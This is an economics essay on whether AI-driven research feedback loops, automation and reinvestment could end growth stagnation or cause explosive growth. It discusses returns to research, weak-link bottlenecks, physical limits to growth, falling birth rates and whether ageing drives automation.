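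In semi-endogenous growth models, research drives growth, but long-run growth depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, which the models take as given. In his study for Open Philanthropy, Davidson estimates a probability of about 75% that models of this kind explain the steady growth of the recent past. These models imply that income per person will grow more slowly as population growth slows.

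The same models imply very fast growth if AI can do research, because the number of researchers would then no longer depend on births. Davidson concludes that both stagnation and explosive growth are plausible this century. He finds steady growth to 2100 harder to justify in theory, since most models produce it only if some parameter has exactly the right value.

### When AI research speeds itself up

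Imagine that AI does all the research, and that better technology supplies proportionally more AI researchers. For example, if a new method halves the computing power each AI system needs, the same chips can run twice as many. Research effort S is then proportional to technology A, and the equation becomes

growth rate of technology = k × A^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1. Each doubling of technology doubles the number of researchers, so growth speeds up only if this in turn more than doubles technology.

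*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that a machine able to design better machines might not lead to an intelligence explosion if ideas get harder to find quickly enough. The mathematician I. J. Good had written in 1965 that it "unquestionably" would. With r at 0.32 and λ at 1, each doubling of technology takes about 4.4 times as long as the one before, so progress keeps slowing even though machines do all the research.

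The value of r for the whole economy may be a poor guide to AI, because r differs between fields and is far higher for computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip doubled roughly every two years, or about 22 times over the 45 years that Bloom's team studied. Research effort rose 18-fold in that time, or a little over four doublings, so r was about 5.

Software is harder to judge. Cunningham and his co-authors report that better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model to match GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about 9.5 doublings of efficiency. If the number of researchers working on the problem grew tenfold, which is only a guess, r was nearly 3.

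But AI researchers also need computing power for experiments. In a 2023 debate with Matt Clancy in Asterisk, Tamay Besiroglu said that the computing power used to train AI systems had been doubling every six months. If computing power for experiments grew at that pace for seven years, it doubled 14 times, and r was only about 0.7. So the software loop looks strong if people were the scarce input, but too weak if experiments were. The difference matters because AI can replace the people but would still need the experiments.

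Two feedback loops can also accelerate progress together when one alone would not. If AI does the research on both software and chips, progress in either one increases the number of AI researchers available to both. Progress then accelerates if the two values of r add up to more than 1. A software loop with an r of 0.7 would slow down on its own, but it would accelerate if chips added more than 0.3. The chip loop takes longer, though, because a better chip design adds no researchers until the chips are manufactured.

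Forethought, a research group, puts the odds that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at roughly 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production, where a richer economy builds more chips. These are judgements based on qualitative arguments, so the ranking deserves more weight than the percentages.

### A surge without a loop

Even if r is well below 1, AI could still cause a sharp break, because a very large one-off increase in research effort would produce a burst of growth that later fades. The condition above is only about whether growth keeps speeding up.

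The table shows the idea production function's results for the whole economy if research effort jumps once and then keeps growing by 4% a year, with r = 0.32 and λ = 1. In the Asterisk debate, Besiroglu uses a thousandfold increase to illustrate what AI might add.

| One-off jump in research effort | Technology after ten years (start = 1) | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 1.3% |
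| 10-fold | 1.8 | 6% |
| 100-fold | 3.5 | 13% |
| 1,000-fold | 7.3 | 22% |

The last two rows would be sharp breaks by any reasonable standard, although growth eventually returns to 1.3% in every row. The figures are surely too high, since they assume that a thousand times as many researchers make progress a thousand times as fast from the first day, and drug trials and factories would not keep up. But the arithmetic shows that "ideas are getting harder to find" is a weak argument against a temporary surge, even if it is a good one against endless acceleration.

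In *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), Samuel Hammond predicts that AI will speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, before the economy settles down again. He struggles to imagine growth staying at 30% a year.

### Putting the extra output back to work

The only feedback considered so far is from technology to research. A growing economy can also reinvest its output in machines, chips and laboratories. Erdil and Besiroglu work out when this is enough to make growth accelerate.

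Let α (alpha) be the share of production inputs that the economy can accumulate, meaning that it can get more of them by spending money. Capital counts, but human workers don't. Production then follows

output = A × K^α

where K is the stock of accumulated inputs. Suppose K and research spending both grow by x% a year. Technology grows by r × x, by the definition of r, and the accumulated inputs add another α × x. Output therefore grows by (α + r) × x.

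If α + r is above 1, output grows faster than its inputs. Reinvesting a constant share of output then makes the inputs grow faster, and growth accelerates. With r at 0.32, this requires α to be above 0.68.

Today α is about a third, since that is roughly capital's share of income. The sum is about 0.65, well short of 1, so the model does not predict acceleration in recent decades. AI would raise α by shifting tasks from workers to capital, which investment can expand. If it took over tasks that now earn slightly more than half of all wages, α would pass 0.68.

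This threshold is surprisingly low, but crossing it doesn't produce a sharp break. In this model, once the economy has settled onto its new path, output has to double about four times before the growth rate doubles, even if α is 1. If α is only 0.7, output has to double about 50 times, which would take more than a thousand years at today's growth rate.

A sudden break needs a faster start. Erdil and Besiroglu find one in the possibility of building artificial workers quickly and cheaply. In a second calculation they hold technology constant and let the economy invest in both machines and AI workers. Growth exceeds 30% a year if the cost of the hardware to replace one worker is below

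$150,000 × (share of output saved)^(10/7)

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the hardware to run an AI that can replace one worker costs about $15,000, based on hardware prices and a guess at how much computing the human brain does. At that cost, an economy would have to save about 20% of its output for growth to become explosive, which is a normal rate. If the true cost is ten times higher, it would have to save everything it produces. The guess about the brain could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so the calculation shows that explosive growth is possible, but not that it is likely. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

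*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of feedback in a model economy with several research sectors. Progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if these feedbacks together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In the paper's simulation, AI takes over all software research but only 5% of tasks in other sectors, and output still goes to infinity within six years.

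The early part of such a path might look unremarkable. On the simplest hyperbolic curve that reaches infinity in six years, the growth rate takes three years to double for the first time, and all its later doublings happen in the remaining three. Halfway through, growth would have risen from, say, 3% to 6%, which a boom could also explain.

A result this extreme should make us suspicious of the model, and the authors call their simulation a simple one. The simulation also leaves open how hard the remaining 95% of tasks would be to automate. They find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if AI takes over tasks fast enough, so the main uncertainty is the speed of automation.

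### Slow growth lowers the estimate of r

Economists estimate r from past growth. In the steady-growth formula, r is the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. So if growth is slow while research keeps expanding, the estimate of r is low.

If American technology had grown twice as fast since the 1930s with the same increase in research, the estimate of r would be about 0.64 instead of 0.32, and α would only have to pass 0.36 for growth to accelerate. Capital's share of income is already close to that, so a little automation would have been enough.

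On this reading, stagnation makes an AI-driven break less likely, because the disappointing growth of the past half-century is evidence that research has low returns, and low returns weaken all the loops above.

The United States had no shortage of new researchers. If such a shortage had been the only reason growth slowed, r would stay the same and AI would supply the missing researchers.

The patent study by Fort and her colleagues implies that growth fell because firms got less out of everything except inventing. If so, 0.32 is too low an estimate of what research itself can do. That helps the case for AI only to a limited extent, because the same firms would have to put AI's inventions to use.

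### When a few tasks hold up the rest

In all the models so far, progress in one kind of work is a fairly good substitute for progress in another. Many economists think this assumption is wrong. For example, a company that completely automates its accounts can't sell many more boilers if it still needs people to install them.

Clancy explains this using a model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in which every invention requires many tasks, none of which can be skipped. If machines do half of the tasks instantly, invention doesn't speed up until the displaced workers retrain and help with the rest. Invention then takes half as long, but the gain is a one-off, as it was for the scientist whose AI does 80% of the work.

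Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call the remaining tasks "weak links". How much they matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If AI becomes infinitely good at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

provided σ is below 1. Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so perfect automation of it would raise output by less than 1%. Perfect automation of half of all paid work, or a third of the economy, would raise output by less than a fifth.

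These small gains depend on σ. If σ is 0.5, perfect automation of that same third raises output by half, and if σ is 0.75, output more than triples. The formula also counts displaced workers as idle, though in practice many would move to the tasks that still need people.

Besiroglu makes this last point against Clancy, arguing that AI could raise output by a factor of ten to a hundred even if it could never do a quarter of all tasks. As a rough check, the formula gives about a 1.8-fold rise in output if AI does three-quarters of all work perfectly and σ is 0.3. If all the displaced workers then move to the remaining quarter, each of those tasks has four times as many people, and the total gain is about sevenfold. This is close to the bottom of Besiroglu's range, even with the pessimistic value of σ.

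Much of the disagreement is therefore about how long automation takes. A sevenfold gain adds about 22 percentage points to annual growth if it arrives over ten years, 7 if it takes 30 years and 2 if it takes a century. Besiroglu thinks AI will take over most tasks within a few decades, because companies can expand computing power much faster than earlier generations could redesign factories. Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks", including licences, clinical trials, crops that take a season to grow and customers who prefer to deal with a person.

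Assuming AI can do the vast majority of human work, Besiroglu sees a 65% chance that growth will be at least ten times its past rate for a decade or more, while Clancy puts the chance at 10% to 20%.

Jones and Tonetti simulate two speeds of automation. If automation continues as it has in American business generally, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the old trend. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth passes 6% by 2030 and is close to 10% by 2040. In that case, income becomes infinite by about 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

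The slower simulation is closer to past experience, but the historical data behind it are uncertain. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks firms had automated and when. They estimate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks they did. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. They describe the paper as preliminary.

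Weak links also make a late, sudden break more likely. With a σ of 0.3 and no one changing jobs, perfect automation of 95% of the economy raises output less than fourfold. Automating the last 5% removes the limit. Besiroglu argues that obstacles slowing growth before then could therefore make the eventual jump larger.

Decades of automation without faster growth don't rule out a break, because growth could stay slow until the last few tasks are automated. However, growth would look just as slow if those tasks were never automated.

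### Further objections from Hammond

Hammond's first objection is that the models are fragile. In the simplest version, with technology held fixed, growth fades if α is even slightly below 1 and accelerates without limit if it is slightly above. The objection applies less to Erdil and Besiroglu's model, whose condition holds for any α above 0.68. Davidson also found that steady growth depends on an exact value at least as often as explosive growth does.

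Hammond's argument about r is stronger. He expects the returns to research to fall towards zero without a major breakthrough, and then no achievable α would be enough. A constant r already allows for ideas getting harder to find, so his argument requires them to get harder at an increasing rate. Nobody can test this at the relevant scale, because Bloom's team observed a 23-fold increase in research and the AI scenarios involve far larger ones.

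Hammond also doubts that gains in one business add up to gains for the whole economy. A pizzeria might get more productive the more it sells, but eventually people tire of pizza and buy hamburgers, and not every method for making pizza works for hamburgers. In some economists' models, a stream of new products absorbs the gains from scale and keeps growth steady. Davidson found two awkward implications in one such model, by Pietro Peretto: the number of firms should grow faster than the population, and output would become infinite if a government banned new firms.

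The last objection is that customers' time and preferences may limit growth. People have only 24 hours a day to enjoy what AI produces, and as goods get cheaper they may spend more of their money on human company and service. Hammond points out that machines can already pour coffee, yet cafés still pay baristas. If people want a human to do something, better technology can't remove that bottleneck. This is a plausible limit on growth in the long run, but a less convincing reason why growth couldn't be very fast for ten or twenty years, while most of the world is still poor.

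### AI as a way to keep growth at 2%

AI could do more and more research without changing the growth rate, an outcome between stagnation and explosion. In a simple example from Clancy, machines take over 1% of research tasks each year, which frees people to work on the rest. The remaining tasks also take 1% more hours each year, because ideas are getting harder to find. The two effects cancel out, and the economy keeps growing at 2%.

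The real pace would have to be quicker. According to Bloom and his co-authors, whom Hammond quotes, the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. If the number of human researchers stopped rising, AI could fill the gap in Clancy's kind of model by taking over half of the remaining research tasks every 13 years. AI would be doing three-quarters of all research after 26 years and seven-eighths after 39, but income per person would still be growing at the same rate.

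That would be a remarkable technological achievement, but it would not raise the growth rate. The table shows technology growth for other speeds of automation, again with an r of 0.32.

| Time for AI to take over half of the remaining research tasks | Growth of technology per year |
|---|---|
| 13 years | 1.7% |
| 5 years | 4.5% |
| 2 years | 12% |
| 10 months | 30% |

Some evidence indicates that automation has been doing this for decades. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, they would have lost at least 87% of their growth in total factor productivity since then. The estimate depends on the same ChatGPT data, and it falls to 57% with a lower σ. Still, it suggests that automation has kept growth going without speeding it up.

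The history of computing fits this well. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, according to a remark by Charles Jones quoted in the economics blog Conversable Economist (2026). Yet growth stayed near 2% through the arrival of electricity and computers, as Clancy points out. Growth might have been much lower without them, though its steadiness is usually taken to mean that great technologies make little difference to it.

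If this pattern continues, AI would end stagnation without causing a break in growth. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the AI newsletter Interconnects, predicts something similar within AI research. It argues that AI will become central to building new models, but that friction and duplicated effort will grow as companies add more AI, so progress will look closer to linear than exponential.

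Besiroglu replies that earlier machines each took over a narrow range of tasks, whereas a general AI could take over many at once. Jones accepts that large gains are possible, but argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of weak links, which delays it. The two views are compatible until AI can do most of the work, after which their predictions differ greatly.

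### Whether the loop is already running

The best current test comes from Cunningham and his co-authors, who look at AI research alone. They ask whether progress in AI would keep accelerating if companies stopped adding human researchers and computing power for training. Their condition for continued acceleration is a more detailed version of r above 1. It adds the effect of better algorithms on further algorithmic research to the effect of more capable models on the same research.

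They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests of AI systems. They estimate that each extra point must make AI research at least 15% more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. Since the launch of coding agents, the gain has been around 9% a point. Over a ten-point rise, research productivity would have to quadruple, but at 9% a point it rises only about 2.4-fold.

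So the loop exists but is too weak to sustain itself. The authors also see signs that it is getting stronger, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Two of them, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The gap between 9% and 15% is not large for an estimate that imprecise.

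The 9% is based on reported gains in the productivity of engineers who use AI. This year, AI companies have published more about how their models contribute to research, including in the documents that accompany new models. This evidence is useful but self-reported, and people can easily misjudge how much faster a tool makes them. Outsiders still lack the most informative figures, such as how quickly algorithms improve inside the companies and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

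Rapid progress wouldn't show that the loop of AI improving AI can sustain itself, either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this loop to an epidemic, which keeps spreading only if each case causes more than one new case. Progress feeds on itself if each improvement in AI leads to more than one equally large improvement in the next generation, and the effect dies away if it leads to less than one. Better research methods or more money can speed up progress in either case without moving the loop across that threshold. A company's models could therefore be improving faster than ever, with AI writing most of its code, while the loop is still too weak to sustain itself.

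A self-sustaining loop in AI research also would not necessarily reach the rest of the economy. Cunningham and his co-authors distinguish narrow abilities, such as making AI training more efficient, from the broad ones that most paid work requires. AI could become extremely good at improving its own training while remaining mediocre at running a hospital or building a house. AI progress would then break sharply from its old trend, but economic growth might not.

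## The argument that steady growth cannot last

Even if AI only keeps frontier growth at 2% a year, that growth has to end at some point. Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On* (2021), turns this into a reason to expect upheaval. His argument has three steps:

1. Growth of a few percent a year is far faster than the historical norm, and it began only a couple of centuries ago.
2. It can't continue for another ten thousand years.
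3. So the future holds stagnation (growth slows or stops), explosion (growth speeds up until it hits a limit) or collapse (a disaster ends it).

He compares the world to a plane accelerating down a runway, whose passengers should expect either to take off or to stop.

The dispute over the old records doesn't affect the first step of the argument. Karnofsky thinks science shows the same pattern. Isaac Asimov's history of discoveries starts in 4 million BC, but 553 of its 654 pages cover the years after 1500. Books like this are biased towards recent events, but probably not by enough to explain such a large imbalance.

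### More economies than atoms

For the second step, Karnofsky assumes growth of 2% a year for 8,200 years:

1.02^8200 ≈ 3 × 10^70

He takes a high estimate of the galaxy's mass and treats all of it as hydrogen, the lightest element, which gives about 5 × 10^69 atoms. Nobody could leave the galaxy in that time without travelling faster than light, so each atom would have to support about six economies the size of today's.

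The argument that steady growth cannot last comes from Hanson's *Limits to growth* (2009). He calculates that if world output doubled every 15 years for 10,000 years, each atom within a million light years would have to support 10^140 people at today's living standards. Vinding quotes these figures in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* (2017).

Errors in the astronomical estimates hardly affect the argument. At 2% a year, output grows tenfold every 116 years, so a thousand times as many atoms would allow only about 350 more years of growth.

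Vinding also collects some nearer limits, worked out by the physicists Seth Lloyd and Tom Murphy.

| What keeps growing | What it would require | Years from now |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power, doubling every two years | The most a kilogram of matter can compute | 250 |
| Energy use, at 2.3% a year | Solar panels over the whole Earth, including the oceans | 400 |
| Energy use, at 2.3% a year | All the energy the Sun gives off | 1,350 |
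| Energy use, at 2.3% a year | All the energy of the galaxy's stars | 2,500 |
| Output, at 2% a year | Six of today's world economies per atom | 8,200 |

### Whether value needs matter

A day before Hanson's post, the economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2009) that economics is about value, not matter. He saw no reason why a shortage of atoms should stop growth if people came to accept vivid virtual goods in place of real ones.

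Several readers replied that simulations run on matter too, and a finite amount of matter can do only a finite amount of computing. Expanding into space doesn't help for long, because even at nearly the speed of light, the volume within reach grows only with the cube of time. From year 1,000 to year 2,000 of the expansion, that volume would grow eightfold, while 2% annual growth would multiply output by about 400 million.

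That limits how many virtual worlds there can be, but each one might still become more and more valuable. Karnofsky responds to this in a follow-up, *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, by imagining a single experience worth 10^71 times the world's current annual output. Someone who valued it that much, and didn't mind risk, would accept almost certain death for a 1 in 10^71 chance of having it. If the galaxy had one person for every atom and they all took this gamble, they would probably all lose.

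Karnofsky then imagines a perfect year, in which every second is worth as much as the world's current annual output. If every atom in the galaxy were a person living such a year, an economy growing 2% a year would still reach their combined value in about 9,000 years. He says 9,150, because he counts ten times too many seconds in a year. After another 1,200 years of growth, each of those lives would have to be 20 billion times better.

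Karnofsky says this argument isn't a proof. He assumes that 2% growth means 2% more of whatever makes output valuable, but growth statistics don't quite measure that. Suppose people always spend 5% of their income on computing, and each dollar buys 40% more computing every year. That adds about 2% a year to measured growth, even if nobody enjoys the extra computing. Measured output could become enormous without anyone valuing it as highly as Karnofsky's gamble requires. But computing power growing at that pace would reach Lloyd's limit in about 250 years, so the example doesn't show that growth can continue forever, and the second step of the argument holds up well.

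### From "not forever" to "soon"

The third step is much weaker, because a limit 8,200 years away provides almost no information about growth this century. If growth had to end within the next 82 centuries and was equally likely to end in each, the chance of it ending in this one would be about 1.2%.

We could get a higher figure by considering how recently fast growth began. If we are living at a random point in an era of fast growth that has lasted 200 years so far, the chance that it ends within the next 100 years is one in three. But this estimate would be the same if the galaxy had unlimited atoms, and it doesn't show whether growth would end in an explosion or a slowdown.

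The New Atlantis similarly criticizes the environmentalist slogan that endless growth is impossible on a finite planet. The slogan is true by definition, but it implies little about what happens before growth reaches the limit, and forecasts of collapse have been wrong since Malthus.

Growth could also end gradually. If the growth rate fell steadily from 2%, halving every century, output would level off at about 18 times its present size. No generation would live through a sudden break in growth, and the economy would never come near a physical limit.

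Growth by constant amounts would avoid the problem too. If the economy added 2% of today's output every year, it would be only 165 times its present size after 8,200 years. So if productivity grows by constant amounts, as Philippon argues, progress could continue at a steady pace for thousands of years.

Vinding sees at least a 10% chance that growth has already peaked. To illustrate a gradual decline, he assumes in one model that world growth falls after 1965 in a mirror image of its earlier rise. Growth drops to 1.8% in 2037, 1% in 2082 and 0.5% in 2162, while the yearly gain in output stays near $3 trillion. The model fits only roughly, since it implies 2.5% growth for 2012, when the actual figure was about 3.5%.

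Karnofsky accepts that growth might "fall gradually from here". He bases his view that stagnation is not the most likely outcome on Roodman's extrapolation of the long acceleration in growth, not on the number of atoms. Without that extrapolation, the argument gives no reason to expect an explosion rather than a slowdown.

Karnofsky's three outcomes also aren't mutually exclusive. By his own figures, output could double every year for at most about 250 years, or every month for at most 20 years. Growth would then have to slow, so an explosion would lead to stagnation. An explosion could also come after centuries of stagnation. We can't infer from the list how likely each outcome is, or in which order they might come.

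Slower growth also takes longer to reach the limit. At 1% a year, output takes about 16,300 years to grow as much as it would in 8,200 years at 2%. Stagnation therefore weakens the case for a break if that case rests on growth being unsustainable.

### Bostrom's four futures

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) sorts possible futures by how far technology eventually gets, not by how fast the economy grows. Humanity might die out, collapse and recover repeatedly, settle on a plateau, or reach what he calls a posthuman condition, in which technology or wealth has radically changed human life.

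Unlike Karnofsky, Bostrom argues directly against the plateau. He asks what could stop technology for good at a level not far above today's. The laws of physics seem to allow much more than people can do now. A long series of difficult but achievable steps would only delay progress. A deliberate halt would have to cover every country and last for tens of thousands of years. He concludes that a permanent plateau is unlikely, and less likely the further ahead we look.

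This is a good argument about the very long run, but it doesn't help predict growth this century. A 300-year plateau would barely affect Bostrom's conclusion, even though it would last through the lives of everyone now alive and their grandchildren.

Bostrom's framework also allows a gradual rise to the posthuman condition. An economy growing by only 0.5% a year would be almost 150 times larger after a thousand years. He notes that people who expect a singularity usually believe it will be both sudden and soon, and that these are separate claims. Even if technology will one day transform human life, the change could be slow, or it could be sudden but thousands of years away.

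### Fewer people, fewer ideas

Population is a much nearer limit on growth than the number of atoms. Women must have about 2.1 children each, on average, to keep a population steady, and *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think* reports that they now have fewer in almost every country in the Americas, Europe, and southern and eastern Asia. Births are also falling faster than forecasters expected. United Nations demographers predicted 350,000 births in South Korea in 2023, but there were 230,000.

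Charles Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, works out what this could do to living standards. In the semi-endogenous model, in which ideas get harder to find, a constant population still makes discoveries indefinitely and income keeps rising, though ever more slowly. If the population keeps shrinking, income rises only to a ceiling:

final income / today's income = (1 + g / (γ × η))^(γ/λ)

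Here g is today's growth in income per person, η (eta) is the rate at which the population shrinks, and γ (gamma) measures how strongly a larger population raises income in the long run. As before, λ measures how much extra researchers speed up progress. Jones sets both g and η at 1% and γ at about a third. Income then levels off at only 60% to 90% above today's level. If ideas didn't get harder to find, it would level off at 170% above today's level.

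At that rate of population decline, his formula implies that technology gets halfway to its ceiling in roughly 50 to 75 years. The paper gives 85 to 133 years, which matches a population shrinking by 0.5% a year.

Jones calls this outcome the Empty Planet because the population dwindles and knowledge stops growing. He finds that population and income can both grow without end if governments adopt the best policies on births early enough, but that waiting too long could make the Empty Planet permanent. In his example, if they wait until productivity growth has fallen to about 0.1% a year, even the best policy leads to that outcome. By then there is so much knowledge per person that the ideas additional people would produce are worth too little to justify reversing the population decline.

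Better education could partly make up for having fewer people, but Jones told Stanford Graduate School of Business that it can't do so if the number of people shrinks towards zero. There is more room to add researchers in the nearer term. For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* suggests that the world has missed many talented researchers because China and India were poor and because women faced barriers to becoming inventors. Finding such people would help for decades, but it would be a one-time gain.

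Jones says his results are not a forecast. A population has to shrink for a very long time before it dies out, and groups with high birth rates might eventually reverse the decline. He adds that AI might produce enough ideas to keep living standards rising with fewer people.

### Hanson's deadline

Hanson reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler argument. In *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate* (Overcoming Bias), he argues that the number of innovations each year is roughly proportional to the size of the economy. A smaller economy would also have less use for large factories and complex systems, which pay off only at scale.

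Hanson argues that if output keeps halving at regular intervals, all future output adds up to a finite amount, and so does all future innovation. A reader objected that innovation would slow down in a shrinking economy but not stop. That is correct for any particular year, but it is consistent with Hanson's claim about the total.

Overcoming Bias' *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?* estimates that amount. Hanson assumes that the world economy grows for another 30 years, doubling every 24 years, and then shrinks as fast as the population. The innovation still to come, measured in years at the old growing pace, is then

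30 + D × log₂(1 + H/D)

where D is the doubling time during growth and H is the halving time during decline.

| Children per woman | Population halves every | Innovation still to come |
|---|---|---|
| 1.68 | 120 years | 92 years' worth |
| 1.48 | 60 years | 73 years' worth |
| 1.05 | 30 years | 58 years' worth |

After that, Hanson expects a pause that could last for centuries, until well after birth rates recover. Human-level AI could prevent it by replacing the missing people, but only if it arrives before the decline has gone too far. He thinks developing it in time would be quite a challenge, and calls it an "off chance" in Overcoming Bias' *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*.

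The estimate is rough, since innovation has not always kept pace with output. But changing the birth rate affects the estimate less than one might expect, and Hanson and Jones reach the same main conclusion with their models. Their agreement is weaker support than it seems, because both assume that fewer people means fewer ideas.

### A race that AI need not win

As the research workforce shrinks, growth depends more on whether AI can make up for the lost researchers in time, but the decline doesn't make AI any more likely to do so.

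Suppose there is a 40% chance that AI can replace human researchers before the pause. If the population were still growing, modest economic growth would continue even if AI failed to replace them. A shrinking population makes economic growth depend entirely on AI, but it doesn't make AI more likely to succeed. The chance might even be lower than 40%, because a smaller population has fewer people to work on AI and less money to spend on it.

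If only AI can restore growth, and growth does speed up while the world's population shrinks, AI is more likely to be the reason, because most of the other possible causes depend on having more people. This does not show that AI will restore growth.

On Hanson's assumptions, falling birth rates won't begin to shrink the world economy until the 2050s, and he allows for decades' worth of innovation after that. His doubts about AI look too pessimistic now that AI does much of the work in some kinds of research. If AI can replace researchers within the next few decades, falling birth rates will hardly have affected the outcome. They matter most if the last research tasks prove very hard to automate, because fewer people would be working on those tasks every year.

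A shrinking population could make an AI-driven break in growth more likely only by changing how people behave. Employers who can't find workers might automate more, or societies might refuse to tolerate stagnation for long, if Thiel is right that it is unstable.

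## Whether slow growth pushes money and politics toward AI

Slow growth could speed up AI development. Employers who can't find staff might buy machines instead, investors might put their money into AI because they have no better options, and governments desperate for growth might accept risks they would otherwise refuse. But a slow-growing economy also has less to spend on research and chips.

### Ageing countries buy more robots

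The best evidence concerns labour. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Demographics and Automation*, argue that ageing leads firms to automate because it makes one kind of worker scarce. In their model, workers up to the age of 55 do the physical work of production and older workers do support jobs. A firm gives a production task to a machine when

wage / worker's productivity relative to the machine > cost of renting the machine

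As a population ages, workers who can do physical jobs become scarcer and their wages rise, so more tasks pass this test.

Acemoglu and Restrepo tested the idea on 60 countries. They compared the increase in industrial robots per thousand workers between 1993 and 2014 with the change in the ratio of people over 55 to people aged 21 to 55. They used forecasts to extend the ageing measure to 2025, because a robot lasts about 12 years and its buyer has to plan for that period.

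Countries that aged faster added more robots. The ratio used to measure aging rises by 51 percentage points in Germany over the period and by 28 in the United States. A 20-point difference is associated with about three more robots per thousand industrial workers. That is half the gap in robot adoption between the two countries, and about the same as the average increase across all 60 countries.

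New technology could instead be affecting how fast countries age, if young workers move to where it creates jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore predicted each country's ageing from its birth rates between 1950 and 1984, which can't have depended on how many robots it would later buy. Using the predicted ageing barely changed their estimate.

Ageing countries also invent more of these machines. The same 20-point difference goes with a 24% rise in robot patents relative to other patents. Germany and Japan export robots worldwide, so a shortage of workers in a few countries can speed up automation elsewhere.

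### Whether AI follows the same pattern

The robot results don't necessarily apply to AI. Acemoglu and Restrepo found no effect of ageing on computer imports or computer patents, and AI is more like a computer than a welding robot. That fits their theory, because they study a shortage of people who do physical work, and AI so far mostly does desk work. They also found that countries with slower population growth didn't buy more robots once they accounted for the mix of ages.

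Nguyen (2026) tests this more directly in *Aging Economies and AI Adoption*, using a language model to read how 89,380 firms in 144 countries described recent changes to the way they work. Only 1,656 firms, or 1.9%, described adopting AI, automation or robots. Adoption was more common in countries with older populations. The chance that a firm had adopted was 0.6 percentage points higher for every ten additional people over 64 per 100 people of working age.

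Nguyen found a similar link to ageing among firms that explicitly mentioned AI or machine learning, but there were only 221 of them. His estimates are also imprecise for advanced economies, which matter most for frontier growth. The United Nations expects the world's ratio of old people to workers to rise by about ten points between 2025 and 2050. On Nguyen's estimate, that would raise adoption only from 1.9% to about 2.5%. The effect could grow as AI becomes more common, but ageing clearly won't determine how fast firms adopt it.

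Evidence from Europe suggests the opposite. Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, studied AI adoption in 24 industries across 15 EU countries from 2021 to 2025. Firms adopted AI most where workers aged 25 to 49 predominated, and less where many workers were under 25 or over 50. This pattern was weaker in industries more exposed to AI. Adoption was also lower where more firms reported lacking data or expertise, so a shortage of workers can slow adoption if the missing workers are those who know how to install AI.

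Both results can be true. Employers in an ageing country have a reason to automate, but a particular firm may find it harder to do so if its own staff is older.

In South Korea, more than a quarter of small companies with recruitment problems said generative AI was helping them cope, according to the Cyprus Mail (2026). More than half of the firms that had adopted AI said it had replaced individual tasks, but 95.5% reported no reduction in team size. AI seems to be filling gaps in these firms, which is a long way from the full replacement of workers that could cause a break in growth.

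### Ageing is not the same as slow growth

Even if ageing speeds up AI, that doesn't show that slow growth does. Ageing may both slow an economy and lead its firms to automate, so slow growth and automation could appear together without one causing the other. To isolate the effect of slow growth, one would compare two countries with the same mix of ages, one of which has had weaker productivity growth.

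A country with weaker productivity growth would have lower wages and so less reason to automate, as Trammell and Korinek's argument about robots implies. Without its slow decades, the United States might now produce about 80% more per hour of work. If wages were higher by the same proportion, firms would be willing to pay 80% more for a machine that does a worker's job. If the cost of such a machine halved every year, firms in this richer United States would start buying it about ten months sooner.

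On this path, slow growth delays adoption only slightly. The price of AI is falling so quickly that even much lower wages delay adoption by less than a year.

Where AI is developed doesn't suggest that a shortage of workers drives its development. The United States leads in AI, though it is ageing more slowly than the average rich country. China fits the theory better, since its working-age population peaked around 2015. But Germany and Japan lead in robots and not in AI.

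### Whether investors had nowhere else to go

Slow growth might also push money into AI by making other investments less attractive. Suppose a fund expects an AI project to return 6% a year. It will turn the project down if ordinary businesses return 8%, but accept it if slow growth has cut their return to 4%.

Ageing could add to this effect, because people tend to save more as they get older. Nguyen notes that older economies may therefore have cheaper capital, which could explain some of the automation he attributes to scarce labour.

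Low interest rates help most with projects that pay off far in the future. A promise of $100 in 20 years is worth about $82 today at a real interest rate of 1%, but only $46 at 4%. AI research, fusion power and new cities are all such projects, so low rates don't explain why investors chose AI over the other two.

The rival explanation is that investors are responding to progress in AI itself, and the timing strongly supports it. American productivity grew slowly from about 2005 to 2022, and real interest rates were close to zero for much of the 2010s. If a lack of alternative investments were enough to cause a surge in AI investment, the surge should have come in those years. Companies did invest in AI then, but the surge came after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, when interest rates had risen and productivity growth was picking up.

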